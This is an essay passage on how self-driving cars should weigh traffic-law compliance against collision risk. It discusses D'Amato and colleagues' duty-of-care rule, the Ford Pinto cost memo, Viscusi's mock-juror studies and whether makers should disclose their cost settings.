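In 2016 Gerdes and Thornton suggested treating most traffic law as a cost, because human drivers do. Gerdes later took a stricter view with D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues in *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). They argue that driving rests on a social contract made up of the traffic code and the court decisions and legal principles around it. A car that follows this contract has met its ethical duties and doesn't also have to work out what is best for society.

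The central idea is the duty of care, the legal duty to take reasonable care not to hurt others. The car owes this duty to every road user separately, and may not breach its duty to one person to help another. It may break the traffic code only if all of the following hold:

1. A collision is imminent, and breaking the code is necessary to avoid it or make it less severe.
2. The car can't avoid the collision while obeying the code.
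3. The car predicts that obeying would cause greater harm.
4. The manoeuvre doesn't breach the duty of care to anyone else.

The list follows the "necessity" defence in American law, which lets a court excuse someone for breaking a rule when there was no other reasonable way to prevent a greater, imminent harm. In a Californian case about reckless driving to a hospital, the judge wrote that citizens need not "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code".

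To implement this in software, D'Amato and colleagues put three zones around the car. The car may have to brake uncomfortably for anyone in the outermost zone. The middle zone marks the minimum distance that satisfies the duty of care. The innermost zone is the car's outline plus an allowance for sensor error, and the planner treats a predicted entry into it as an imminent collision.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out on a road with a double yellow line, too close for a self-driving car to stop. If the oncoming lane is empty, the car may cross the line to avoid her, as long as it can soon return to lawful driving or stop safely. If another car is approaching and swerving would bring it inside the middle zone, the self-driving car must stay in its lane and brake as hard as it can, even if it will hit her.

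The planner checks only whether a collision will happen and whether a path would bring a new person into danger. Here "harm" means any collision, regardless of severity, so the planner never has to compare the pedestrian's injuries with those of the oncoming driver. It therefore doesn't need the injury estimates that Gerdes and Thornton considered unreliable, and no programmer has to decide whose life counts for more.

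But the rule can forbid a swerve that would greatly reduce the expected number of deaths. Say that braking would leave the pedestrian with a 12% chance of dying. Swerving would save her but pass the oncoming car too closely, with a 2% chance of a collision, and one in ten such collisions would kill one person. The expected number of deaths is 0.002 for swerving and 0.12 for braking, yet the rule requires the car to brake. A defender can say that the oncoming driver did nothing to enter this situation, and that a car with half a second to spare shouldn't trust such figures. But the ratio between the two risks would have to be wrong by a factor of 60 to make them equal, so the defense has to rest mainly on the first argument.

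How often this happens depends on the size of the middle zone. D'Amato and colleagues warn that too large a zone would take away evasive options and slow ordinary driving. They want its size to reflect the vehicle's limits, the traffic code and what others can reasonably be expected to do. An engineer therefore still has to balance risk against mobility when choosing the distance.

American law even has a well-known formula for what is reasonable. In a 1947 case about a barge, Judge Learned Hand wrote that a person is negligent if

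$$B < P \cdot L$$

B is the burden of a precaution, P is the probability of the harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Comparing B with P times L is the expected-cost calculation from the crosswalk. Juries usually hear only that people must use reasonable care, so they may never think in these terms. Still, a legal duty of this kind doesn't clearly replace a cost function, because it may just leave the jury to weigh the costs after the crash.

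The proposal is much stricter than most human drivers about breaking the law to avoid delay. Unless a collision is imminent, the car must obey every clear rule, including the speed limit. The software has more leeway in interpreting vague rules. If the law lets drivers cross the centre line to pass an "obstruction", the software may count a double-parked van as one. If the law has no such exception, the car must wait behind the van.

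D'Amato and colleagues accept that requiring self-driving cars to follow traffic law may reduce mobility. In return, a city that changes a traffic rule would immediately change how every self-driving car drives. They want developers who think a rule is pointless to raise it publicly with regulators instead of programming cars to follow only some laws. The argument is strong for speed limits, which officials can revise street by street. It is weaker for situations involving delivery vans, because a city would have to foresee thousands of small situations in which crossing a painted line is sensible.

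### What happened to the company that wrote the sum down

Since the 1970s, carmakers have had a practical reason to prefer rules to assigned costs. In 1973, two Ford employees calculated the costs and benefits of preventing fuel leaks when vehicles roll over. A fix would cost $11 for each of 12.5 million vehicles, or about $137 million. It would prevent 180 deaths valued at $200,000 each, 180 serious burns valued at $67,000 each, and 2,100 burned vehicles valued at $700 each. The total benefit was $49.5 million, much less than the cost of the fix.

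The magazine *Mother Jones* published the figures in 1977, in an article about the Ford Pinto, a small car whose fuel tank could rupture when another car hit it from behind. The memo became the standard example of a company trading lives for money. In *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case* (1991), the legal scholar Gary Schwartz pointed out that the memo covered vehicles from every American maker and wasn't about the Pinto's rear-end crashes. Ford had sent it to the federal safety regulator, which was also the source of the price it put on a death. The judge in the best-known Pinto trial kept the memo out of evidence. The jury awarded 125 million dollars in punitive damages, which the judge cut to 3.5 million.

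The memo's real weakness was the low value it put on a death. Ford used 200,000 dollars, but the fix would have been worthwhile at any value above about 690,000. Ford's figure is roughly 1.5 million dollars in today's money, about a tenth of the current official figure. A cost-benefit analysis with a better number would have favoured the safer design, though most people drew a different lesson from the memo.

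In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how jurors react when a company weighs the cost of a safety fix against the lives it would save. He gave almost 500 people eligible for jury service short descriptions of a carmaker that had left a dangerous design unchanged, in some versions after doing such an analysis. People tended to punish the company more heavily when it had done the analysis. Using a higher value for a life didn't protect the company and seemed to raise the damages, perhaps because the jurors took the larger number as a starting point.

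Mock jurors who read a page alone may judge differently from a real jury that hears experts and deliberates. The mock jurors also knew that people had died, which makes any decision to save money look worse. Even so, a company lawyer who read these results would advise against putting a price on a pedestrian's life in writing. The engineers would still have to choose how fast the car passes parked vans, but they would record that choice as a distance or a comfort setting, which would make the same trade-off harder to find.

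### Whether makers should publish their costs

The case for publishing the costs is strongest for people outside the car. Passengers who dislike a taxi's driving can use another company, but pedestrians can't choose which cars pass them. Outsiders could also catch mistakes in published costs, such as the low cost assigned to hitting a pedestrian in Google's patent.

Reed and colleagues want the public to help set a car's goals. They surveyed more than 2,000 people in Britain and held two workshops about a self-driving city bus. Participants broadly agreed, among other things, that such vehicles should protect all road users equally and shouldn't take risks to save time or money.

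Since every trip carries some risk, the participants presumably meant noticeable risks, or ones a good driver wouldn't take. The workshop participants strongly suggested that vehicles should always obey rules, while the survey respondents preferred breaking a rule to injuring someone. Reed and colleagues propose showing people simulated driving and asking whether it is acceptable. This seems much more useful than asking for principles, because someone who refuses to trade any safety for time may be quite content with a bus that passes parked cars at 30 km/h.

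Companies can object that publishing the settings would reveal trade secrets, or that other drivers would exploit them by cutting in where they knew the car would yield. But drivers can learn when the car yields by watching it for a week, so secrecy would do little to stop them. A better objection is that the numbers would mislead, because a planner's crash penalty is a poor guide to how often it crashes. A planner that only imitates human driving also has no such penalty to publish.

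The other serious problem is how juries might react to a published price. If it leads them to award higher damages after a crash, a law that forces makers to publish will encourage them not to calculate one. Viscusi later argued in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* (2015) that companies should use the value of a statistical life, which is far higher than the figures many had used, and that the law should protect their risk analyses in return. The protection would have to be limited to analyses that use an adequate price and honest probabilities, or it would also cover a memo like Ford's.

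Makers could also disclose their costs to a regulator without publishing them. German law already requires makers to show the authorities how they assessed a vehicle's risks. It also requires operators to store 13 kinds of data when something goes wrong, including when a supervisor approved a manoeuvre. None of these covers the options the planner rejected or their estimated costs.

The public would understand figures about behaviour more easily than weights. A company could state how fast its cars pass a row of parked vans, how much room they leave a cyclist, and how long they wait behind a stopped vehicle before crossing a solid line. Outsiders could then work out the implied prices. By the earlier figures for a busy street, a car that waits five minutes to avoid a 1 in 10 million chance of killing someone behaves as if a life were worth about 410 million dollars. Outsiders could time the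 wait themselves, but they would need the maker's data to estimate the risk.
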